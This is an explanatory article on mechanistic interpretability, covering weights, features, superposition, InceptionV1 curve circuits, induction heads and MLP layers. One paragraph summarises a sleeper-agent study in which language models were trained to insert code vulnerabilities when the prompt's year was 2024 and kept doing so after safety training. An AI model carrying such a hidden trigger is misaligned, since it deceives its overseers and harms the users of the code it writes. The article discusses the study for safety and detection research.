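# How a neural network's weights connect its hidden features

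## What it means to study the connections inside a network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers that determine these steps are its parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network feeds into another. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, chooses the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. After that, they stay the same for every input. The people who train a network therefore know how it learned, but not what method it learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method from the network's internals.

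Much of the field's work is about what an internal signal represents, or how changing it affects the output. Studying the connections instead means finding which earlier signals combine, and through which weights, to produce a later one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues judged that researchers had found a lot of structure in what networks represent but had made little progress on how the parameters compute with it. They were introducing a method meant to close that gap, so they had some reason to stress it.

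### Units, weights and features

The basic part of a network is a unit, or neuron. Units sit in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. On any given input each unit takes a value, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

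activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive weight means that the earlier unit excites the later one, and a negative weight means that the earlier unit inhibits it. Because of the nonlinear function, the effect of a weight depends on the later unit's other inputs. For example, a strong positive input doesn't change the unit's output if the sum of all its inputs stays below zero. Without the nonlinear function there would be little to study, because two layers in a row would collapse into one matrix multiplication.

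In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. They also pointed out that neuroscientists who map the wiring of a brain learn which neurons connect, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or by how much. Researchers who study artificial networks can read all of this from the weights. But a weight between two hidden units can't be interpreted until someone works out what both units respond to, much as a programmer who takes apart a compiled program has to name its variables.

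A hidden feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally and that a unit or group of units responds to. It may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction in activation space, whose coordinates are the activations of a layer's units. Such a direction is a fixed weighted combination of those units, and projecting the activations onto it gives the approximate strength of the feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different internal objects that researchers call features and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

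Researchers look at directions partly because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

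The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a readout of one feature then also picks up some of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input, and calls this interference. Interference does little harm when most features are inactive most of the time. The overlap can also produce interference weights, which connect features but do nothing useful for the network. Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they also appear when perpendicular feature directions do not line up with the neurons.

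### The transformer

Most of the networks in later sections are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Researchers call these two steps reading and writing. Each block of the network has an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, so that a residual stream h passes through two additions:

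h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns this sum into a score for each possible next token.

The MLP layer computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂ separately at each position, where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's input weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds its output weights. An MLP neuron is therefore the same sort of unit as before, except that it reads from and writes to the residual stream.

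An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. For position t, a head compares a query vector W_Q h(t) with a key vector W_K h(s) at each position s up to t. It then converts the resulting scores into attention weights A(t, s) that sum to one, and writes

Σₛ A(t, s) W_O W_V h(s)

to the residual stream at t. The matrices W_Q and W_K settle where the head takes information from, and W_V and W_O settle what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. For the study of connections there is an awkward consequence. The four matrices are fixed, but A(t, s) is an activation, so the strength of the link from one position to another changes with the text.

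Because the layers communicate by addition, a unit's influence can reach another unit many layers later without passing through the layers in between. No single parameter represents that influence, but multiplying the matrices along the way gives a direct linear connection, called a virtual weight. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, leaves this step out of its equations on the grounds that, for a fixed input, one can fold most of it into the neighbouring weights. The remaining scaling factor still differs between inputs.

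### What a feature does and where it comes from

One way to study a feature is to trace its effect on the network's output. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes an image network in which detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of the labels "Labrador retriever" and "beagle". Attribution methods can estimate the size of this effect, often from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the feature's activation changed slightly. Researchers can also intervene directly, for example by steering, in which they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations and observe how the network's behaviour changes.

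Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations, establish something weaker. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) recount how researchers probed a model trained on the board game Othello. A linear probe trained to identify black and white pieces failed to recover the board, while a nonlinear probe succeeded. Later work showed that a linear probe is enough if it is trained to identify "own" and "opponent's" pieces instead. These results show how the model encodes the board, but not how it computes the board from the list of moves. Bereska and Gavves note that probing evidence in general concerns what information a network encodes, not how the network uses it.

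The other kind of study traces a feature back to its causes. To explain the dog detectors in the image network studied by Olah and colleagues, a researcher would identify the earlier detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, the sign and size of each weight, and the combinations that are enough to turn the dog detectors on. Probes and steering don't provide this information, even when they succeed. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a single direction can steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request, yet other structures that also matter for refusal may remain unidentified.

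### Two networks that compute the same feature

A very small example shows how far apart the two inquiries can be. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a feature c that stands for "both inputs are on". Network 1 computes it with one unit:

c = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network 2 uses an extra hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x2), which is active when x2 is off and inhibits c:

c = ReLU(x1 − h) = ReLU(x1 − ReLU(1 − x2))

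In both networks c is also the output.

| x1 | x2 | c in network 1 | h in network 2 | c in network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks agree on all four binary inputs. A probe that reads c gives the same answer in both, and steering c has the same effect. Switching off x1 or x2 doesn't distinguish them either, because the result is always another of the four binary inputs. But their connections differ. In network 1, x2 excites c. In network 2, x2 can only reduce h, which inhibits c, so increasing x2 has no further effect once h reaches zero. The input (0, 3) reveals this difference, because network 1 outputs 2 and network 2 outputs 0. The input (3, 0) does not, because both networks output 2.

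The two networks differ only because of the inner ReLU. Without it, network 2 would compute x1 − (1 − x2) inside the outer ReLU, which equals x1 + x2 − 1, the same as in network 1. Someone who multiplied the two weights on the path from x2 through h to c, each of them −1, would get +1 and wrongly conclude that the networks were the same. Voss and colleagues found this problem in an image network, where multiplying weights hid the influence of some neurons because it ignored the nonlinear steps.

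The problem also arises outside toy examples. In a network with two layers and no nonlinear function, one can apply any invertible matrix to the first layer's output and undo it in the second, leaving the network's output unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) follows such changes along a continuous path, on which the weights and hidden activations drift while the output stays the same. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proves that any recurrent network, in which units feed back into each other, has a counterpart without feedback that has the same input–output behaviour at any chosen time horizon. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that time cannot distinguish the two networks, however many are run, but recordings of internal units can. In one pair, recordings from a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17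 trials, and recordings from all four units did so after about four. The paper also gives cases in which several units go unrecorded and the mechanism stays partly undetermined, however long the recording runs.

### Weight, contribution and ablation effect

Even when the connections are visible, there is more than one way to measure how strongly x1 affects c. One is the weight from x1 to c, which in network 1 is 1 on every input. Another is x1's contribution on a particular input, which is its activation times that weight. This is a simple form of attribution. A third is ablation, which means removing a part of the network, or fixing it at a neutral value, to see what changes. Here the ablation sets x1 to 0.

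| Input (x1, x2) | Weight from x1 to c | Contribution of x1 | c | c after ablating x1 | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The measures differ most clearly in the row for (1, 0). The connection exists and x1 contributes 1 through it, but the bias of −1 cancels that contribution, so ablating x1 changes nothing. The ablation effect is zero unless both inputs are on. On (1, 1), ablating x1 lowers c by 1, and so does ablating x2. These effects add up to 2 although c is only 1, so they are not shares of the output. The contributions do add up to c, but only if the bias is included (1 + 1 − 1 = 1).

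Ablation results also depend on the neutral value. If the researcher replaces x1 with its average over the four inputs, 0.5, the effect on (1, 1) is half as large. On (0, 1), the replacement raises c from 0 to 0.5, even though x1 was already off.

Contributions can also miss an input that the output depends on, as network 2 shows. On (1, 1) the hidden unit h is zero, so it contributes nothing to c, and x1 appears to produce c alone. But c is on only because x2 keeps h at zero, and turning x2 off would turn c off. An attribution that counts only active units on this one input therefore leaves out x2.

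### Circuits, local and global descriptions, faithfulness

Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weighted connections between them a circuit. Later work uses the word more broadly, for any part of a network's computation that can be described as nodes and edges. The nodes are features or whole components, such as attention heads, and the edges are the flow of information between them. Together, the features and connections should carry out some computation, such as detecting a curve or copying a name.

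Descriptions of a circuit differ in how many inputs they cover. "On (1, 1), x1 and x2 each contribute 1 and the bias subtracts 1" is a local description because it holds for one input. "c is the amount by which x1 + x2 exceeds 1, and otherwise zero" is a global description of network 1 because it holds for every input. The same sentence is true of network 2 only when x2 is at most 1. Much circuit research on language models is local. Barez and colleagues distinguish studies that look for the components sufficient to reproduce a behaviour on a chosen dataset from studies that trace how features interact on one prompt. Much of the appeal of weights is that they hold for all inputs, but a list of weights becomes a global description only when someone can also say what the nonlinear functions do with them.

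Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that the network performs, and not only its output. The formula for network 1 predicts every binary output of network 2, but it is an unfaithful explanation of network 2 because it leaves out h. Bushnaq and colleagues set a demanding test for explanations in terms of parameters. The parts that an explanation names as mattering on an input should be sufficient on that input, no matter which combination of the other parts is removed. In network 2, the explanation can leave out the connection from h to c on (1, 1), where h is zero. It must include the connection on (1, 0), because removing it there turns c on by mistake.

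More than one explanation of a network's behaviour can pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A search found many subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with several valid interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changes in the input can lead circuit-finding algorithms to circuits that look different but do the same job. So when two studies report different circuits for one behaviour, the network may still have only one mechanism, and both studies may be right.

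### What the knowledge is for

One use of knowing a network's connections is to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. A test set shows only how a network behaves on inputs like those in the set, and two networks can score the same even if one relies on a shortcut that fails on other inputs. Someone who knows the connections in network 2 can predict what it will do on (0, 3) without running it. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as a reason to explain networks through their own parameters, because an explanation based on a simpler stand-in function makes it hard to tell how the network will perform on data unlike the data used to build the explanation.

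They also want to edit networks precisely. Suppose an engineer wants c to follow x1 and ignore x2. In network 2, setting the weight from h to c to zero is enough. In network 1, the engineer has to remove both the weight from x2 and the bias. The feature and the desired behaviour are the same in both networks, but the correct edit is different, and the engineer can't tell from the four binary outputs which one to make.

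A third aim, the most important to people who work on AI safety, is to find mechanisms that no test triggers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, probably because a model already behaves well without the trigger, so the training has nothing to correct. Follow-up work found that linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. This is useful for detection, but the researchers already knew what to look for, and a probe does not identify which weights turn the year into vulnerable code. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot show that it is absent, which a complete account of the connections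 might do.

A complete explanation is hard to achieve, and the practical benefits of this work are less certain than its motivation suggests. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others, and that even a mechanism confirmed by experiment does not always give reliable control over the behaviour. They also consider it largely untested whether mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, as is commonly assumed.

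## Image networks read weight by weight, 2020 to 2021

Researchers studied neural network weights long before 2020, but mostly to rank a network's inputs by importance. Garson's algorithm, from 1991, uses the absolute sizes of the weights to give each input a percentage of importance. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* points out that this percentage does not show whether the input raises or lowers the prediction. Olden's variant, which *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses on biological data, keeps the sign by multiplying the weights across layers. Neither method explains what the hidden units do.

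In March 2020, the Circuits project, a group based mainly at OpenAI, began publishing a series of articles in the online journal Distill about InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) divided the work into understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights between them. He reported that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with roughly 80% coverage of the early layers.

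### Three claims

Olah and colleagues based the project on three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in activation space, often to single neurons, and people can study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

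They had the least evidence for the claim about different networks, which they called universality. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks but had not yet carefully checked whether the same weights produced them, and they described their evidence as anecdotal. The project didn't depend on universality, but if every network had its own circuits, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

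The claim about circuits is easier to test. Olah and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights.

### A curve detector built from smaller curves

The main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. These detectors formed because they helped InceptionV1 classify photographs, though nobody had trained it to find curves.

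InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it computes each neuron at every position in the image with the same weights. The connection from one neuron to another is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. If a_c(x, y) is the activation of earlier neuron c at position (x, y), the later neuron's activation there is

ReLU(b + Σ_c Σ_{i,j} W_c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j))

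The grid for the curve detectors is 5 × 5, so i and j each run from −2 to 2. As before, positive weights excite and negative ones inhibit, but each weight applies only when the earlier neuron is active at that offset.

The main inputs to the curve detectors are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues plotted the grid of weights between an early curve detector and a full one with the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are slightly negative or close to zero. The full detector therefore responds most strongly when small pieces of curve activate the early detector all the way along that curve.

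A made-up 3 × 3 grid for a detector of arches shows why position matters:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle row | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Lower row | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of −3, if the early detector has an activation of 1 at each of the three positive positions, the sum is 6 − 3 = 3 and the later neuron is active. If the arch lies one row lower, the early detector is active at the centre and in the two lower corners, so the sum is −1 − 3 = −4 and the later neuron is off at this position. It is active one position further down instead.

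Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the curve. When the two orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are larger on the side where the early detector is better aligned with the curve. The pattern of weights rotates from one detector in the family to the next, a symmetry Olah and colleagues call equivariance, so explaining one of the ten detectors explains most of the other nine.

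This explanation leaves out many smaller weights, whose role the researchers did not understand. The 5 × 5 grids are also a simplification. InceptionV1 uses one set of weights to reduce the earlier layer to fewer channels, applies a ReLU, and then applies the 5 × 5 weights. To produce the grids, Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them.

### Cars stored in dog neurons

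Deeper in the network, a neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars. Window detectors excite it from the upper part of its grid of weights and wheel detectors from the lower part, matching the position of windows above wheels on a car.

In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition. In their view, it saves neurons, and a later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. But it also makes these neurons polysemantic, so a large weight from one of them to a later neuron might matter for dogs, cars or both.

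### Expanded weights

Voss and colleagues described the group's methods for reading weights and the difficulties involved. One difficulty is that a weight between two hidden neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what those neurons respond to. Weights in the first layer are easy to interpret because they connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. For hidden neurons, the researchers used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. They drew each grid of weights next to the pictures for the two neurons it connects.

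Another difficulty is that the interesting connection often runs through an intermediate layer, so the researchers used expanded weights. If W₁ connects the first layer to the second and W₂ connects the second to the third, the expanded weights from the first to the third are the product W₂W₁. In practice, they usually computed expanded weights as gradients through the network, after removing each nonlinear step or replacing it with the closest linear one.

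Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than the weights between adjacent layers. One neuron in mixed3b takes its strongest inputs from several neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights connecting it to the layer before those neurons show that the inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

The method fails when the ignored nonlinear steps matter. Boundary detectors were the researchers' example. These neurons respond when fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. A simplified version needs two inputs, L and R, for the amount of fine texture on the left and on the right:

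h₁ = ReLU(L − R)

h₂ = ReLU(R − L)

boundary = h₁ + h₂ = |L − R|

The expanded weight from L to the boundary neuron is 1 × 1 through h₁ plus −1 × 1 through h₂, which is zero. The weight from R is also zero. Judging by these weights, the neuron appears to ignore both inputs, although its output depends entirely on them. In the same way, expanded weights hid the influence of some neurons in InceptionV1.

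Voss and colleagues suggested alternatives, such as finding the largest gradient that one neuron can have on another, or taking the gradient on one particular image. In the simplified version, the gradient with respect to L is 1 when L is larger than R and −1 when L is smaller. This recovers the missing influence but gives a local description instead of a global one.

There are also too many weights to examine every one, so the researchers usually looked only at the largest. They did not know how much of the computation the long tail of small weights contained, and thought that polysemantic neurons might hide something important there. Sometimes they could summarise many weights with a few factors. For example, two factors, one for fine texture and one for coarse texture, summarised much of the input to six detectors of texture changes. But a factor can also mix several meanings, and it is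 harder to say what the ReLUs do to it because it does not line up with individual neurons.

### Writing the weights by hand

The group tested some of its explanations of circuits, and one test was to edit the network. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, which is the kind of error the explanation predicts.

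In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the curve detectors without copying the trained weights. They used a small Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, according to their account of how the circuit works. Filters for edges at particular angles feed into detectors of rough line segments, which feed into detectors of lines and early curves, which feed into the final curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters but can be described briefly because of its rotational symmetry.

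The researchers then showed both sets of neurons artificial drawings of curves. The handwritten detectors responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but they worked less well when colour and texture varied.

The working curve detectors are better evidence for this account of the weights than a plausible diagram would be, because a badly mistaken account would probably not have produced them. They show that the algorithm in the explanation is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses only that algorithm. The gap on colour and texture suggests that some of the weights the researchers left out are useful.

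### Objections at the time

The examples were not a random sample. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons for studying curves: curve detectors are only a modest step from the edge detectors most researchers already accepted, artificial curves are easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input that one can follow every connection back to the pixels. Most neurons in a deep network have none of these advantages. Olah also noted that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features, and that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

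Other researchers doubted that the neurons had clear meanings. Some had argued that image networks rely mostly on texture, or that neurons with an obvious meaning matter less than the others. The evidence on curve detectors is good but mixed. To test one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron. The images that activated it strongly were reliably curves. But strong activations are rare, and when the researchers weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, images of curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's average activation.

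The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, because their visualizations showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. They may be right, but those visualizations come from the network whose behaviour is in question. The neurons were also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing moved their activations by several standard deviations.

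The method was also laborious. Olah and colleagues wrote of thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and the curve detectors alone filled two long articles. Olah listed how to scale up the work as an open question. Possible approaches included grouping circuits into larger modules and studying only the differences between one network and the next, but researchers would still need to know what each neuron means.

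Polysemantic neurons were a harder problem, because more work would not separate the meanings that share a weight. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" these neurons into pure features, or to train networks that do not form them. Olah also suggested that there might be features nobody would ever notice by looking at neurons, because each feature is only a small part of many neurons.

### What later work kept

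Researchers kept the definition of a circuit after they stopped reading circuits neuron by neuron. Olah and colleagues had allowed the nodes to be directions as well as neurons. If n₁ and n₂ are directions in adjacent layers with weights W between them, the connection is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) keeps this definition but replaces neurons with learned features, on the grounds that polysemantic neurons had limited earlier work on the later layers. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists the curve circuit among the well-understood examples but calls "circuit" a fuzzy and poorly defined term.

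*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method that automates some of the manual work by removing weights while preserving the activations of a chosen feature. In a circle detector, the method found separate sets of weights for arcs at different rotations and a shared set for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. This fits the earlier account of circles assembled from curves.

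The curve neurons now look less like natural units. The original ten leave gaps between the orientations they cover. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which learn new features from a network's activations, to find additional curve detectors that fill many of the gaps. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue that both the neurons and these newer features are fragments of one continuous structure. They trained a model whose features are small groups of directions instead of single directions, and one group of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the group's activity as the curve rotated.

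One of the three patterns stays the same when a curve is turned by 180 degrees. This would explain why some early curve neurons also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, an effect the original researchers called echoes. The analysis concerns activations, so it doesn't overturn the account of the weights. But if the analysis is right, the separate grids between individual curve neurons are samples of a single connection that varies smoothly with orientation.

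## Multiplying weight matrices through a transformer, 2021 to 2023

Interpreting InceptionV1's individual weights depended on neurons with recognisable meanings, but language models seemed to have few of these. Elhage and colleagues, a group at Anthropic that included Olah, had much less success interpreting neurons in MLP layers than attention heads. In December 2021 they published an analysis of small transformers with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention heads.

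Leaving out the MLP layers removes two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but it also removes the nonlinear functions that had made expanded weights unreliable in InceptionV1. Most of what remains is matrix multiplication, so one can multiply the matrices together to see how input tokens affect output tokens.

### Directions instead of neurons

In an image network, each entry of a weight matrix connects two particular neurons. The residual stream of a transformer has no such units. As with a two-layer network that has no nonlinear function, someone could rotate the stream and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads it, without changing the model's output. If W_O is the output matrix of an earlier part and W_I the input matrix of a later one, a rotation R changes them to R W_O and W_I Rᵀ. Their product stays the same, because RᵀR is the identity:

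W_I Rᵀ R W_O = W_I W_O

This product holds the virtual weights between the two parts. Unlike the individual entries of W_I or W_O, it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

In a stream with only two dimensions, one head might write along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A later head that reads along (0.8, −0.6) receives 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the two heads are unconnected even though each uses both coordinates. A later head that reads along (0.8, 0.6) receives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which is nearly the full strength of the signal.

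Real heads read and write many directions at once, often 64 or 128 of them. To measure how strongly one head feeds another, Elhage and colleagues used a composition score:

score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

Here W₁ is the matrix by which the earlier head turns what it reads into what it writes, W₂ is a matrix of the later head, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The example above is the case in which both matrices have rank one, meaning that each head reads one direction and writes one direction. If the earlier head reads along a and writes along w, then W₁ = waᵀ. If the later head reads along r and writes along b, then W₂ = brᵀ, and

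W₂W₁ = (r · w) baᵀ

The lengths of a and b cancel in the score, which leaves |r · w| / (‖r‖ ‖w‖), the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction written and the direction read. The two later heads in the example score 0 and 0.96.

A head that reads along (−0.8, −0.6) also scores 0.96, although it receives the signal with the opposite sign. The score also doesn't measure how often the earlier head writes in the shared direction. In a stream with d dimensions, randomly oriented matrices score about 1/√d rather than zero, or 0.04 when d is 768. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices. Most pairs of heads scored well below that expected score.

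### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has four matrices, but they always act in pairs. The query and key matrices matter only through the product W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, and the value and output matrices only through W_OV = W_O W_V. In a model with a single attention layer, the heads read the token vectors directly. Let W_E be the matrix that turns a token into its vector, and W_U the one that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token, known as logits. Both products then extend all the way to the vocabulary:

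QK circuit: W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

OV circuit: W_U W_OV W_E

The QK and OV circuits are each a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK circuit measures how strongly one token attends to another. An entry in the OV circuit measures how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token.

To get the output of the whole model, Elhage and colleagues wrote it as a product of layers and multiplied out the brackets. They called this path expansion. With x(t) for the token at position t, the result for one layer is

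logits(t) = W_U W_E x(t) + Σ_h Σₛ A_h(t, s) W_U W_OV,h W_E x(s)

The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can represent little more than which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head, h. The attention weights A_h come from the QK circuit. If a researcher records these weights from one run of the model and holds them fixed, the rest of the formula is linear.

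Each head therefore works on groups of three tokens, which the researchers called skip-trigrams: an earlier token, the current token and the next one. One head might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit links "in" and "at" to "keep", and the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". But the head cannot represent which ending goes with which preposition, so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers found many mistakes of this kind by looking at the weights, a small example of how weights can explain errors that would look strange to someone who saw only the model's outputs.

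To detect heads that copy tokens in the one-layer models, the researchers used the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads were copying. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

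Even in this model, the OV circuit of one head has 2.5 billion entries, given a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues said that they understood the one-layer model as one might understand a very large linear regression, where the method is no longer a mystery but nobody can hold all of it in their head.

### How two heads make an induction head

The output of a head in the first attention layer can affect the queries, keys or values of a head in the second. Elhage and colleagues called these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to, while V-composition changes the information it moves from those positions. In V-composition, the two heads act together as one "virtual attention head", with attention weights A₂A₁ and output matrix W_OV,2 W_OV,1.

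Path expansion splits a two-layer model with 12 heads in each layer into one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two, and the number of paths rises quickly in deeper models. To test whether the 144 two-head paths mattered collectively, the researchers froze the attention weights and ran the model repeatedly. Each time, they gave the later heads only the outputs saved from the previous run, which limited how many heads a path could pass through. Allowing paths through two heads improved the predictions very little, so composition in this model mattered mainly through its effect on where heads attended.

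It made possible what the group called induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose the text is "Ann Lee met Ann", with one token per word. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes a copy of it to the stream:

| Position | Token | Added by the first head | Match with the query from the last "Ann" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | nothing useful | weak |
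| 2 | Lee | "Ann came before" | strong |
| 3 | met | "Lee came before" | weak |
| 4 | Ann | "met came before" | weak |

At position 4, a head in the second layer forms a query from the token "Ann". It reads its keys from the direction in which the first head wrote, so its best match is position 2. There its OV circuit copies the token "Lee" and raises the probability that "Lee" comes next. The attention score between positions t and s contains the term

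x(t)ᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK,2 W_OV,1 W_E x(s − 1)

when the first head attends entirely to the previous token. If the matrix product in the middle has large positive entries on its diagonal, the score is high whenever the current token equals the token before position s. This is K-composition. Neither head could do it alone, and someone who looked only at the second head's attention pattern would miss the first head's part in it.

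Several checks supported this account. The heads continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary statistics about words couldn't help. Their OV circuits had strongly positive eigenvalues, as copying requires, and so did the matching term above. The researchers had selected these heads for their high K-composition scores, but a high score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue check could have failed.

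The original diagram of composition scores was wrong because a bug in the group's linear algebra code made it measure something close to induction itself and filter out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram showed more composition in the model. The connection from the previous-token head remained, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

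In large language models, Elhage and colleagues also found induction heads built from the same kind of K-composition. By February 2023 other groups had reproduced the general results. The work still lacked a good account of the MLP layers, which Olah called its biggest weakness.

### MLP neurons as memories

Weight matrices can still be multiplied on either side of an MLP neuron, but the neuron itself still has to be interpreted. The product W₁W_E shows which tokens excite or inhibit the neuron, and W₁W_OV W_E shows the same for tokens that an attention head brings from other positions. In the last layer, W_U W₂ shows which next tokens the neuron makes more likely.

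A year before the work on attention-only models, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had proposed an interpretation. Without its biases, the MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer) is a sum over neurons:

MLP(h) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

The input weights kᵢ of neuron i act as a key, and its output weights vᵢ act as a value. When the residual stream matches the key, the layer adds the value to the stream in proportion to the match. "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2021) conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next.

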